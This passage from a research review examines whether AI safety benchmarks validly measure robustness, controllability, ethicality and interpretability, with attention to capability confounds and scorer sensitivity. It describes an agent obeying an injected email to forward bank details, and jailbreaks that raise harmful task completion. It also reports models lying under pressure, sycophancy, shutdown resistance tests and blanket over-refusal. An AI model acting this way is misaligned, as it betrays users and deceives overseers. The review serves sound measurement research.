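| | Multiple choice or other fixed answers | Judged free response | Agent task in an environment | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | AdvGLUE; MMLU with altered questions | Jailbreak tests in TrustLLM and TrustGen† | AgentDojo†; InjecAgent† | None |
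| Interpretability | Calibration tests in COMPL-AI (a loose proxy) | None | None | None |
| Controllability | None | LLM RuLES†; Petrova and Burden's corrigibility scenarios | Shutdown Resistance; AgentMisalignment; ST-WebAgentBench† | None |
| Ethicality | ETHICS; MoralChoice; BBQ | Contreras's ten policies | MACHIAVELLI; AgentHarm†; ODCV-Bench† | None |

Seven of the 16 cells are empty. The last column is blank partly because the suites include closed models, which outsiders can query but whose internals they can't inspect. The interpretability row has only a proxy. Researchers can measure interpretability in other ways, such as checking whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer, but these suites don't include such tests.

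The benchmarks in the agent column also cover less than their number suggests. Li and colleagues found that 34 of the 40 benchmarks run in simplified sandboxes and 24 report only safety, without measuring whether the agent can do useful work. An agent that refuses everything would score well on those 24, and so might one too incompetent to carry out an attacker's instructions.

None of the suites properly measures all four properties by even one method, let alone two. COMPL-AI comes closest to providing a small matrix because it has both fixed-answer and free-response tests for robustness and ethicality. But its free-response toxicity scores hardly vary. The 12 models' averages for societal and environmental well-being, the principle that covers toxicity, range from 0.96 to 0.99. Guldimann and colleagues score these answers with a toxicity detector, so a politely worded guide to making a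 weapon might pass.

Joining two suites doesn't solve the problem, because they test few of the same models. COMPL-AI's 12 models and TrustGen's 19 have only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B in common. Nobody appears to have run a full multitrait-multimethod test of the four properties, so the evidence on whether they are separate is partial. There is more evidence for robustness and ethicality than for controllability, and very little for interpretability.

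### Benchmarks that fit two properties

Suppose an agent reads an email that contains an instruction to forward the user's bank details, and it obeys. This is a failure of robustness, because an attacker wrote the text to make the agent misbehave, and also of controllability, because the agent took orders from someone other than the person it works for. Both readings fit Ji and colleagues' definitions, so AgentDojo could go in either row.

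How we classify a test changes what its correlations are evidence for. Suppose AgentDojo scores correlate at 0.60 with scores on a jailbreak test, which we count as a robustness test. If we count AgentDojo as a robustness test too, this is a convergent correlation and supports the idea that robustness is a single property. If we count AgentDojo as a controllability test instead, it is a discriminant correlation and suggests that robustness and controllability are hard to tell apart.

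Researchers disagree about whether jailbreak tests belong under safety or robustness. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024) describes jailbreak attacks as part of TrustLLM's safety dimension, and Huang and colleagues also put them under safety in TrustGen. Guldimann and colleagues count resistance to jailbreaks as resilience to cyberattacks, which they place under technical robustness. Ji and colleagues give resistance to jailbreaks as an example of robustness.

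Li and colleagues report that none of their 40 benchmarks mainly targets robustness, but they define robustness in terms of hallucination, errors that build up and inconsistent behaviour. They put the five benchmarks for injected instructions in a separate category. Ji and colleagues' definition of robustness includes adversarial pressure, so those five would count as robustness tests under it and the gap would be much smaller.

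Half of the machine ethics score in DecodingTrust measures resistance to misleading prompts, which is how often a model still recognises an immoral act despite a jailbreak prompt or an excuse added to the description. The other half measures accuracy on ordinary questions from ETHICS, with and without worked examples. GPT-3.5 scores higher overall, at 86.38 to GPT-4's 76.60, but GPT-4 scores higher on the ordinary questions alone, at 96.95 to 93.85.

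We used Wang and colleagues' published sub-scores to calculate how much this choice affects the correlation between ethicality and adversarial robustness, which they measure with a score based on AdvGLUE. Across the six open models, robustness has a correlation of 0.36 with the full ethics score, 0.90 with the score on ordinary moral questions alone, and −0.05 with the score on misleading ones alone. Six models are far too few for these figures to be reliable, but someone could conclude that robustness and ethicality are nearly the same thing from the ordinary questions, or that they are unrelated from the misleading ones. Across all eight models, the correlations are 0.81, 0.95 and 0.66, in the same order. They are closer together because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat the small open models on all these measures.

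Guessing can also make a model look resistant to the misleading questions. Falcon-7B seems to be the hardest of the small models to mislead, but without worked examples it answers only 50.68 percent of the ordinary questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. A model that guesses will judge about half of all immoral acts to be wrong whatever the prompt says, so it will appear to resist manipulation about half the time.

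In TrustGen, the correlation between robustness and ethics can be positive or negative, depending on which score stands for robustness. Across the 19 language models, the published robustness and ethics scores correlate at 0.44. But a researcher who regards jailbreaks as the best test of robustness might use the safety score instead, because it includes them, and safety and ethics correlate at −0.51. Much of that negative correlation comes from two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which have the highest safety scores and the lowest ethics scores. Without them, it shrinks to −0.23, while the correlation between robustness and ethics barely changes, at 0.43. The safety score also covers toxicity and the refusal of harmless requests, so jailbreaks may not be the cause of the difference.

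Researchers can limit the problem by assigning each benchmark to a property before they look at the scores, and by reporting the results for every reasonable assignment. They could base the assignments on Li and colleagues' classification of benchmarks by where the pressure to misbehave comes from. Tests in which an attacker plants text in the environment could count as robustness, and tests of the agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown, as controllability. ODCV-Bench, where the pressure comes from a performance target, would count as ethicality.

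The rule doesn't settle how to classify AgentHarm, where the user makes harmful requests, sometimes with a jailbreak attached. It may be better to split the benchmark. GPT-4o completed 48 to 55 percent of the harmful tasks when the requests were plain and 73 percent with a jailbreak template. The completion rate for plain requests could stand for ethicality and the increase for robustness, although the two scores would share tasks and graders, and therefore some method variance.

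## How much of each score is general capability

Models' scores on a benchmark can differ for reasons other than the property it is meant to test. AdvGLUE counts as a robustness test because attackers have altered its questions, but answering them also takes skill at the underlying language tasks, so a weak model can score badly even on the unaltered questions. If scores on many safety tests depend largely on general ability, those tests will correlate with one another whether or not the properties are related.

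### The capability component

To check for this, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues) starts with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks, including MMLU, two mathematics tests and several tests of common sense. It then standardises the scores on each benchmark.

The next step turns each row into one number. A plain average would give all 12 benchmarks the same weight, whereas principal component analysis chooses the weights that spread the models' totals as widely as possible:

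capabilityᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢ₁ is model i's standardised score on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give a wider spread of capability scores. Benchmarks whose scores rise and fall with scores on the others get more weight. The capability scores run from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small model, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. This component accounts for 70.8 percent of the variance in the 12 sets of scores. If the benchmarks were unrelated, it would account for about a twelfth in a large panel of models.

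Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and correlated the two rankings. They reversed safety scores where necessary so that a higher score always means a safer model. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models tend to be less safe. The capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.675 on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hardly more distinct from capability than the capability benchmarks are from each other. The researchers treat any correlation below 0.40 as low.

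The capability component leaves out some of the skills that models have. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for the scores of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and chose one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. A safety test could therefore be unrelated to the capability component and still depend on a narrower skill, such as keeping track of a long text.

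### Tests of the same property, opposite results

The table gives the correlations with capability for the chat models, with the benchmarks sorted by the property that they are supposed to measure.

| Property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | ANLI | 0.815 |
| Robustness | AdvGLUE | 0.655 |
| Robustness | Three jailbreak tests | −0.284 to −0.428 |
| Ethicality | ETHICS | 0.822 |
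| Ethicality | BBQ, answerable questions | 0.768 |
| Ethicality | BBQ, unanswerable questions | −0.373 |
| Ethicality | MACHIAVELLI | −0.499 |
| Ethicality | Sycophancy | −0.668 |
| Controllability | LLM RuLES, basic | 0.416 |
| Controllability | LLM RuLES, adversarial users | 0.161 |

ANLI, a set of language questions that people wrote to fool the models of its day, is now close to an ordinary ability test. So is AdvGLUE. Ren and colleagues found that the language tasks it draws on correlate with capability at 0.617 even without an attacker's changes, so the changes did not make AdvGLUE more distinct from a capability test.

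More capable models did slightly worse on the jailbreak tests, but the correlations are weak. With 26 models, a value of −0.31 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.1. It is safer to conclude that resistance to jailbreaks did not improve with capability than that it declined.

Image classifiers show a similar contrast. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard for classifiers, has a correlation of 0.979 with accuracy on ordinary photographs. Accuracy under gradient-based attacks has a correlation of −0.418 with accuracy on ordinary photographs. However, the first correlation comes from a panel of ordinary classifiers, while the second comes from a panel made up almost entirely of classifiers trained to resist such attacks, many of them versions of the same few networks trained at different strengths. If stronger training lowers ordinary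 accuracy, the negative correlation may mostly reflect that effect.

Scores for ethicality are even more divided. More capable models are much better at the moral judgements in ETHICS, but they are also more sycophantic, meaning they more often repeat the answer the user seems to prefer. They also do worse on MACHIAVELLI, although scores on it differ so little that the models' ranking means less. On BBQ, a bias benchmark, they do better on one half and worse on the other.

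Ren and colleagues did not test transparency, because they found no well-established benchmarks for it. The nearest they come to interpretability is calibration, which COMPL-AI also uses as its interpretability score. Suppose one model is always 90 percent confident and is right 90 percent of the time, and another is always 60 percent confident and is right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. Yet the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, gives them 0.09 and 0.24. This is because it adds two terms:

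Brier score = calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

where p is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence. The second term shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. On MMLU questions, calibration as measured by the Brier score correlates at 0.955 with accuracy. A measure that uses the first term alone correlates at only 0.201. Whether calibration looks like capability therefore depends on which of two standard formulas a tester picks.

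### Knowledge measures and propensity measures

Ren and colleagues suggest that the ethicality scores split because the tests measure different things. ETHICS measures knowledge, or whether a model can recognise the right answer, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure propensity, or how a model tends to behave. Recognising a wrong act takes the same knowledge and reasoning as other exam questions, so it should improve with capability. But a more capable model is not necessarily more likely to act on that knowledge, just as a person can know that flattery is dishonest and still flatter their boss.

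The answer format can't explain the whole split, since the sycophancy test, like ETHICS, has fixed answers to choose from. But ETHICS and the propensity tests also cover different subjects, which could contribute to the split. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) allows a better comparison because it measures both knowledge and propensity on the same questions. Testers first ask a model a neutral question to find out what it takes to be true, and repeat the question to check that the answer is stable. They then pressure the model to say something else. For instance, a model might say that a product has a defect when asked neutrally, but tell a customer that it has none. Testers score the neutral answer for accuracy and count the contradiction as a lie.

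Across 27 models, the correlation with training compute was 0.873 for accuracy and −0.599 for honesty. The negative correlation may be partly due to the scoring. Under this definition, a model can lie only if its neutral answers are consistent, and smaller models are inconsistent more often, so they have fewer chances to be scored as lying. Still, nothing in the results suggests that honesty increases with accuracy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which uses the same definition of honesty, also reports that larger open models were more accurate but not consistently more honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 68.99 percent for honesty with extended reasoning and 74.24 percent without it.

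Capability doesn't always make propensities worse. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports that among small open models that read images, larger models were less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.96 between size and sycophancy. The models scored fantasy characters, and the larger ones based their scores more closely on the pictures. Seeing a picture clearly may help a model give an honest score, but it doesn't help a model that only has to disagree with a user. Ren and colleagues warn against assuming that a propensity measure is independent of capability, and recommend calculating the correlation each time.

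### Removing capability from a correlation

Suppose a robustness test and an ethicality test correlate at 0.60, and that they correlate with capability at 0.80 and 0.70. A partial correlation is what remains between the two tests after removing the part of each that capability predicts. To find it, a researcher predicts each set of scores from capability with a straight line, subtracts the predictions and correlates the remainders. A formula gives the same result directly:

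partial r = (r(RE) − r(RC) × r(EC)) / √((1 − r(RC)²) × (1 − r(EC)²))

R stands for robustness, E for ethicality and C for capability. If capability were the only link between the two tests, their scores would correlate at 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56, which is only 0.04 below the 0.60 correlation. Dividing that difference by the denominator, 0.43, gives about 0.09. Among equally capable models, then, a robustness score would be almost no help in predicting an ethicality score.

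With 26 models, a partial correlation of 0.09 has a confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.5. The estimate is also accurate only if the capability score contains no error. If the score's reliability were 0.90, correcting for the error would raise the correlations with capability to 0.84 and 0.74 and change the partial correlation to −0.06.

Because a partial correlation must lie between −1 and 1, the formula also sets limits on the correlation between two tests over the same models, given each test's correlation with capability. ETHICS and the sycophancy test, which both stand for ethicality, must correlate at −0.13 or lower. ANLI and the jailbreak test whose correlation with capability is most negative both stand for robustness, but they can't correlate above 0.17. ANLI and ETHICS, which stand for different properties, must correlate at 0.34 or higher. Tests of the same property should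 have higher correlations than tests of different properties, but both same-property pairs here must have lower correlations than ANLI and ETHICS.

Whether to remove capability from a score depends on how capability affects it. Removing capability is right when it raises or lowers the score without being part of the property, as when a model looks robust to jailbreaks only because it is too weak to write anything harmful. It also makes sense when comparing developers' safety work, since a developer shouldn't get credit for safety just because its models are larger.

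In other cases, capability is part of the property. A model has to understand a disguised request to notice that it is harmful, and it has to foresee an action's consequences to give good moral advice. Adjusting these scores for capability would remove much of what matters. Anyone deciding which model to deploy should look at the unadjusted score, because they need to know how the model will behave, whatever the reason.

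Capability can also be a proxy for something else, such as a developer's budget. Developers with more money may build more capable models and also spend more on safety training, in which case controlling for capability would remove part of the training's effect. The calculation is the same in all these cases, so we can't tell from a partial correlation of 0.09 which one applies.

The choice of which component to remove also matters. Desai and colleagues found that ethics benchmarks correlate more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, and they suggest removing the first principal component of all their benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks measure safety, so the component might include a general tendency to behave safely, and removing it could make the properties look more separate than they are. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by building their component from ability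 tests alone.

### Whether the correlations hold for other models

One objection to this method is that it describes the set of models tested rather than the benchmarks. More capable models tend to come out later, when developers know more about safety training, so benchmark scores could correlate with capability only because both improved over the same years. The correlation could also change while the questions stayed the same. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge where knowing less counts as safer, the correlations with capability are between −0.81 and −0.88. If developers began to remove such knowledge from their largest models, the correlations would weaken and might become positive.

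Ren and colleagues accept that the correlations can change, and they recommend recalculating them regularly as new training techniques appear. They also tested 27 base models, most of them earlier versions of the chat models from before chat training, and some correlations differed greatly between the two groups. On one jailbreak test, the correlation with capability was −0.79 for base models and −0.31 for chat models. On BBQ's unanswerable questions, it was 0.31 for base models and −0.37 for chat models. The differences were much smaller for sycophancy (−0.66 and −0.67) and ETHICS (0.70 and 0.82). The objection is therefore much stronger for some tests than for others.

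The panel was also narrow. All 26 chat models had open weights and dated from 2024 or earlier, and eight were different sizes of Qwen-1.5. Desai and colleagues got similar results for models from before and after October 2024, which suggests the general pattern is not confined to one generation. Individual figures are less stable. For example, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks across 21 models, but −0.16 across 40, though the difference could be due to chance.

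Studies of newer models give mixed results for robustness. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested ten models on tasks with and without a flaw in the information they received, such as a missing detail or a wrong description of a tool. It measured the share of its original score that each model lost, so a weak model didn't look robust just because its score was low to begin with. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3, the three most capable models, lost less than half as much as the others on average. But the correlation between capability and the share lost was weak and, with ten models, not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were one point apart on the capability index, yet on one set of tasks V4-Flash lost more than ten times as much.

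*CAVEAT* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from capability. It measures how often a shopping agent makes the best purchase when the environment steers it toward a worse one. GPT-5.6-Sol made the best purchase 51.7 percent of the time at low reasoning effort and 90.0 percent at high effort. The two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 scored 11.7 and 0.0 percent at low effort. Finding the best purchase takes skill even without steering, so some of the improvement could come from better shopping ability. But the models did worse with steering than on the same decisions without it, so the scores don't measure shopping ability alone.

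For ethicality, the newer results mostly agree with the older propensity measures. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's general rating and its tendency to behave safely, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the highest-rated models, was among the least safe. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests 15 models on scenarios about human rights, GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score by 0.54 points but was barely better at avoiding harm than Kimi-K2.6, whose capability score was 1.06 points lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

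The evidence on sycophancy is thinner. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, when pressured with false claims, OpenAI's o3 gave up correct answers 18.0 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 only 13.0 percent. However, GPT-4.1 was already so inclined to accept statements as true that it had little room to become more agreeable. The study covers only six models, so it shows little more than that resistance to pressure doesn't automatically come with capability.

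All of these comparisons are between different models, which can differ in training as well as ability. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) ran the same tests on ten models in ten languages, which allows a comparison within each model. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, MMLU accuracy correlated at −0.47 with attack success rate, so attacks worked less often where accuracy was higher. This could be because some models, or some languages, do better on both tests. Subtracting each model's average and each language's average rules this out and shrinks the correlation to −0.03, so a model that was unusually accurate in one language was no harder to attack in that language.

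## Whether benchmarks for the same property agree, and how much the scoring method matters

Campbell and Fiske's first criterion is that tests of the same property should agree. Two tests can fail it because capability raises scores on one and lowers them on the other, because their creators meant different things by "bias" or "refusal", or because their scorers rate the same answer differently.

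### Benchmarks with the same label

Desai and colleagues labelled each of their 56 benchmarks by what its creators said it measured. Seventeen benchmarks cover four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge. The other 39 cover seven safety concepts: refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias. In RICE terms, most of these belong to ethicality, though some refusal benchmarks use jailbreaks and could count as robustness. None tests interpretability.

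The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. On four, the best models scored so close to the median that a ranking meant little. On the other four, the scorer rejected answers because of how models worded them. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, were to answer with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that followed the instructions and answered "west" got no credit, and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on all 52 questions.

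Desai and colleagues ranked the models on each of the remaining 48 benchmarks and correlated the rankings for every pair of benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.29 higher between benchmarks with the same capability label than between benchmarks with the same safety label. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative. A model's rank on one bias benchmark may therefore be useless for predicting its rank on another.

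Among the capability benchmarks, two reasoning benchmarks agree with each other, but no better than they agree with knowledge benchmarks. Apart from summarisation, the average correlation between benchmarks was the same whether or not they shared a capability label. The capability benchmarks therefore meet Campbell and Fiske's first criterion but fail the later ones, whereas many of the safety benchmarks fail the first.

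A ranking ignores which questions each model got right, so Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers on the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. They used the simplest form of item response theory:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's level on a latent trait and b is the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them twice, once with a single θ per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, using separate θs should hardly improve the predictions.

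They measured the improvement in AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Adding the second θ raised AUC by 0.012 for pairs with the same capability label and by 0.032 for pairs with the same safety label. The gain was 0.062 for refusal paired with over-refusal, where models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. By this measure, two safety benchmarks with the same label differ more than two capability benchmarks do, but less than refusal and over-refusal do. For an ethics benchmark paired with a capability benchmark, the gain was only 0.012, so the answers gave no more reason to separate ethics from capability than to separate two capability benchmarks.

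The method assumes that each benchmark measures one trait, and Desai and colleagues warn that this is probably false for some benchmarks. However, they got similar results from the rankings. The gap between capability and safety labels was also wider among models released from October 2024 onward (0.38) than among older ones (0.21).

### Shared format and shared concept

Several of the bias benchmarks report separate scores for gender and race, which allows a comparison close to Campbell and Fiske's. If the benchmarks measured gender bias as such, BBQ's gender score should correlate with the gender scores of other benchmarks. But correlations between scores for different groups on the same benchmark were, on average, 0.72 higher than correlations between scores for the same group on different benchmarks. Some of this difference may not be a flaw in the benchmarks, since a model biased about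 gender may well be biased about race too, but that doesn't explain why different benchmarks agree only weakly about the same group.

Desai and colleagues then tested whether two benchmarks agree because they share a concept or because they share a score format. They distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free responses that must match a set answer, and free responses graded by an LLM judge. When they regressed agreement on both factors, the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they grouped the formats into LLM-judged and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058, so sharing a concept no longer predicted agreement.

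The second regression is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and LLM judges graded all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the others. The "format" coefficient therefore mostly reflects the conceptual difference between refusal tests and ability tests. This leaves little for the label to explain except the difference between reasoning and comprehension, and models rank in nearly the same order on both.

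The multiple-choice part of SGBench is the only refusal benchmark scored without a judge. Its rankings were more like those of other multiple-choice tests than those of the judged refusal tests, and its scores correlated at about 0.5 with two tests of logical reasoning. The format may explain this, but SGBench's two parts may also measure different things, because the multiple-choice part tests whether a model knows which option is safe, while the other tests whether it tends to refuse harmful requests.

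Changing the judge model made little difference in this study. When Desai and colleagues regraded four benchmarks with Llama-3.3-70B instead of Qwen3-30B, none of their main statistics changed by more than 0.06. However, both judges used the same instructions, which can matter more than the choice of judge.

### What BBQ measures

When OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only bias result they reported was accuracy on BBQ, according to Desai and colleagues. One BBQ question is "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", and the last is correct. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may just be bad at noticing when a text doesn't give the answer.

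To find out which label fits BBQ better, Desai and colleagues calculated a relabelling statistic:

average |r| with reasoning benchmarks − average |r| with other bias benchmarks

The vertical bars mean the sign of each correlation is ignored. The result was 0.15 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning than with bias.

BBQ accuracy averages scores on answerable and unanswerable questions, but among the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, only scores on the answerable half rose with capability. BBQ's link with reasoning may therefore come mostly from the answerable questions. The gym question is an unanswerable one, so it may not be the best explanation. The other bias benchmarks also agree poorly with each other, so BBQ could be a decent measure of bias and still disagree with them because they are worse.

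DecodingTrust's fairness test had a similar result, with a statistic of 0.14 in favour of knowledge. In this test, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as age, education, race and gender, and it gets a worse score if its predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of actual inequality may predict larger gaps and so score worse. By contrast, the statistic for OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, strongly favoured its existing label, at between −0.62 and −0.52 for three capability labels.

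### Swapping the scorers

Existing benchmarks usually differ in both their prompts and their scorers, so a low correlation between two of them doesn't show whether the prompts or the scorers are responsible. Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the effects of prompts and scorers in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They took five benchmarks whose harm categories are all based on AI companies' usage policies, and graded the answers to each benchmark's prompts with all five scorers. Each scorer consists of a judge model and its instructions, scale and threshold.

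The table shows what happened to the answers to one set of prompts, from the benchmark ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Share of answers it marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any degree of answer to the question | 0.97 |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | about 0.45 |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | A serious breach of usage policy | about 0.29 |
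| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 0.12 |

The same models, giving the same answers, could therefore look almost entirely unsafe or mostly safe depending on the scorer. Across all the combinations, swapping the scorer produced a median standard deviation of 0.155 in the unsafe rate, compared with 0.099 for swapping the prompts. The scorer mattered more for eight of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the difference suggestive, which seems right given its p-value of 0.05.

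A scorer that changes the average unsafe rate affects correlations only if it shifts some models' rates more than others'. If a strict scorer raised every model's rate by 20 points, the models would keep their order and every correlation would stay the same.

Models' safety rankings changed with the prompts and scorer, mainly in the middle of the ranking. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest models, and two "abliterated" models, whose tendency to refuse had been removed, were always among the four least safe. But a model fine-tuned for finance moved by nine places, even after Khan and Hadfield-Menell had left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which marked nearly everything unsafe. A few extreme models can produce high correlations between scorers that disagree about most of the models in the middle.

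Even small changes to a judge's instructions can change a model's safety score. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm, and had it grade six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent across the versions. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure or framing could move it by 20.1 percentage points.

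Most of this variation came from copyright, where the rate differed by 39.6 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and harassment didn't vary at all because the judge found no harmful answers. It is easier to disagree about whether a paraphrase of copyrighted text is harmful than about whether bomb-making instructions are. The models' order was fairly stable, with an average rank agreement of 0.89, where 1 means identical order, but models with similar scores often changed places. Zhang doesn't say which version was most accurate, since finding out would require human ratings.

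### Agreement by type of harm

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also built a multitrait-multimethod matrix, with types of harm as the traits and benchmarks as the methods. To apply Campbell and Fiske's same-method criterion, they compared two average correlations for each type of harm: the correlation between different benchmarks' scores for that type, and the correlation between that type and other types on the same benchmark.

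| Type of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
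| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Four of the ten types pass, but by at most 0.029. With 13 models, a single correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value from about 0.45 to 0.94, so differences this small are meaningless. It makes more sense to treat the first six types as a group, because benchmarks agree well about each of them and a model that helps with fraud also tends to help with malware. We would expect this if models differed mainly in how readily they comply with harmful requests. The three abliterated models probably strengthen the pattern, because removing refusals makes a model less safe on every type of harm.

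The last three types fail instead because the benchmarks don't agree with each other, and agreement is lowest for privacy. A model's privacy rank on one benchmark predicts its ranks on other harms in that benchmark better than it predicts its privacy rank on other benchmarks. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched the categories by name only, so "privacy" may cover different requests in each benchmark.

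The answers that scorers disagreed about most help explain this. One common kind of prompt asked how surveillance cameras or data breaches can expose private information. Some scorers marked any substantial explanation as unsafe, while others did so only if the answer gave usable steps. Another kind asked how the model would react if someone collected a person's travel history without consent, and scorers disagreed about whether reflecting on the scenario was harmful. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) likewise reports that LLM judges are less reliable on subjective criteria and nuanced harms. Many tests of ethicality depend on such judgements.

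### Multiple choice and free response

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether the answer format changes safety scores. The main study collected 60,112 scored responses from six models on four benchmarks. A smaller experiment gave five of the models 220 questions twice, once with answer options and once without.

| Test | Multiple choice | Free response | Difference in points |
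|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share not sycophantic) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Without answer options, scores rose by about 5 to 20 points on the three safety tests but fell on MMLU, so free responses don't simply make every test easier. On the sycophancy test, the options include the answer the user would like to hear, and a model may be less likely to give that answer when it isn't listed. But a program scored the multiple-choice answers, while an LLM judge graded the free responses using a different rubric for each test. Lenient grading may therefore account for some of the increase on the safety tests.

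Some evidence suggests that the answer options themselves affect scores. In the main study, one setup split each question into parts for separate copies of the model, and most copies never saw the options. Measured safety fell by 7.3 points. Gringras then showed the options to every copy on a sample of TruthfulQA and BBQ questions, which recovered between 40 and 91 percent of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. A program scored all of these answers, so the recovery can't be due to the judge. The new instructions also told each copy to consider the options, which may have helped.

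The size of the format effect also depends on the model. On sycophancy, removing the answer options raised GPT-5.2's score by 2.9 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 32.9, so Opus replaced GPT-5.2 in first place. Gringras's published scores for the five models are enough to calculate a small matrix for sycophancy and bias (measured by BBQ). Higher scores are better on all four measures.

| | Bias, multiple choice | Sycophancy, multiple choice | Bias, free response |
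|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, multiple choice | −0.57 | | |
| Bias, free response | 0.31 | 0.55 | |
| Sycophancy, free response | −0.03 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Less biased models appear more sycophantic when both properties are tested with multiple choice, but less sycophantic when both are tested with free responses. Five models are too few to support either conclusion, and the correlation of 0.80 depends on only five bad answers out of 600 on BBQ, three of them from Llama 4. Still, published claims about how two properties are related often rely on one format and not many more models.

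Cruder scorers can distort results more. For the benchmark on refusals, Gringras compared an LLM judge with a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. Their agreement was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the program would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed much more closely, at 0.86.

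### Generalizability analysis

A reliability figure usually covers one kind of error, such as the difference between two runs. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, covers several kinds at once. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes it as a way to estimate how well a score from one set of conditions would hold under others that the researcher considers equally acceptable.

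The analysis splits the variance in scores into components. The variance between models is what the tester wants to measure. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks also add variance, but they don't affect the order of the models. Interactions, which arise when one model does unusually well on a particular benchmark or with a particular judge, are harmful because they can change that order.

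Gringras applied this to a composite safety score, the average over four benchmarks and four ways of running the model, which range from a direct question to setups with several calls. The generalizability coefficient is

G = V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × benchmark)/4 + V(model × setup)/4 + V(rest)/16)

where V is a variance component. A value near 1 means that the models would keep their order if someone replaced the benchmarks and setups with similar ones.

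The estimate of G was 0.251, with a confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The interval is wide because only five models had complete data. The estimate is also unstable. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.00 before Gringras excluded faulty records. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59 percent of the variance, more than any other component. Using 12 benchmarks and eight setups would raise G to an estimated 0.51.

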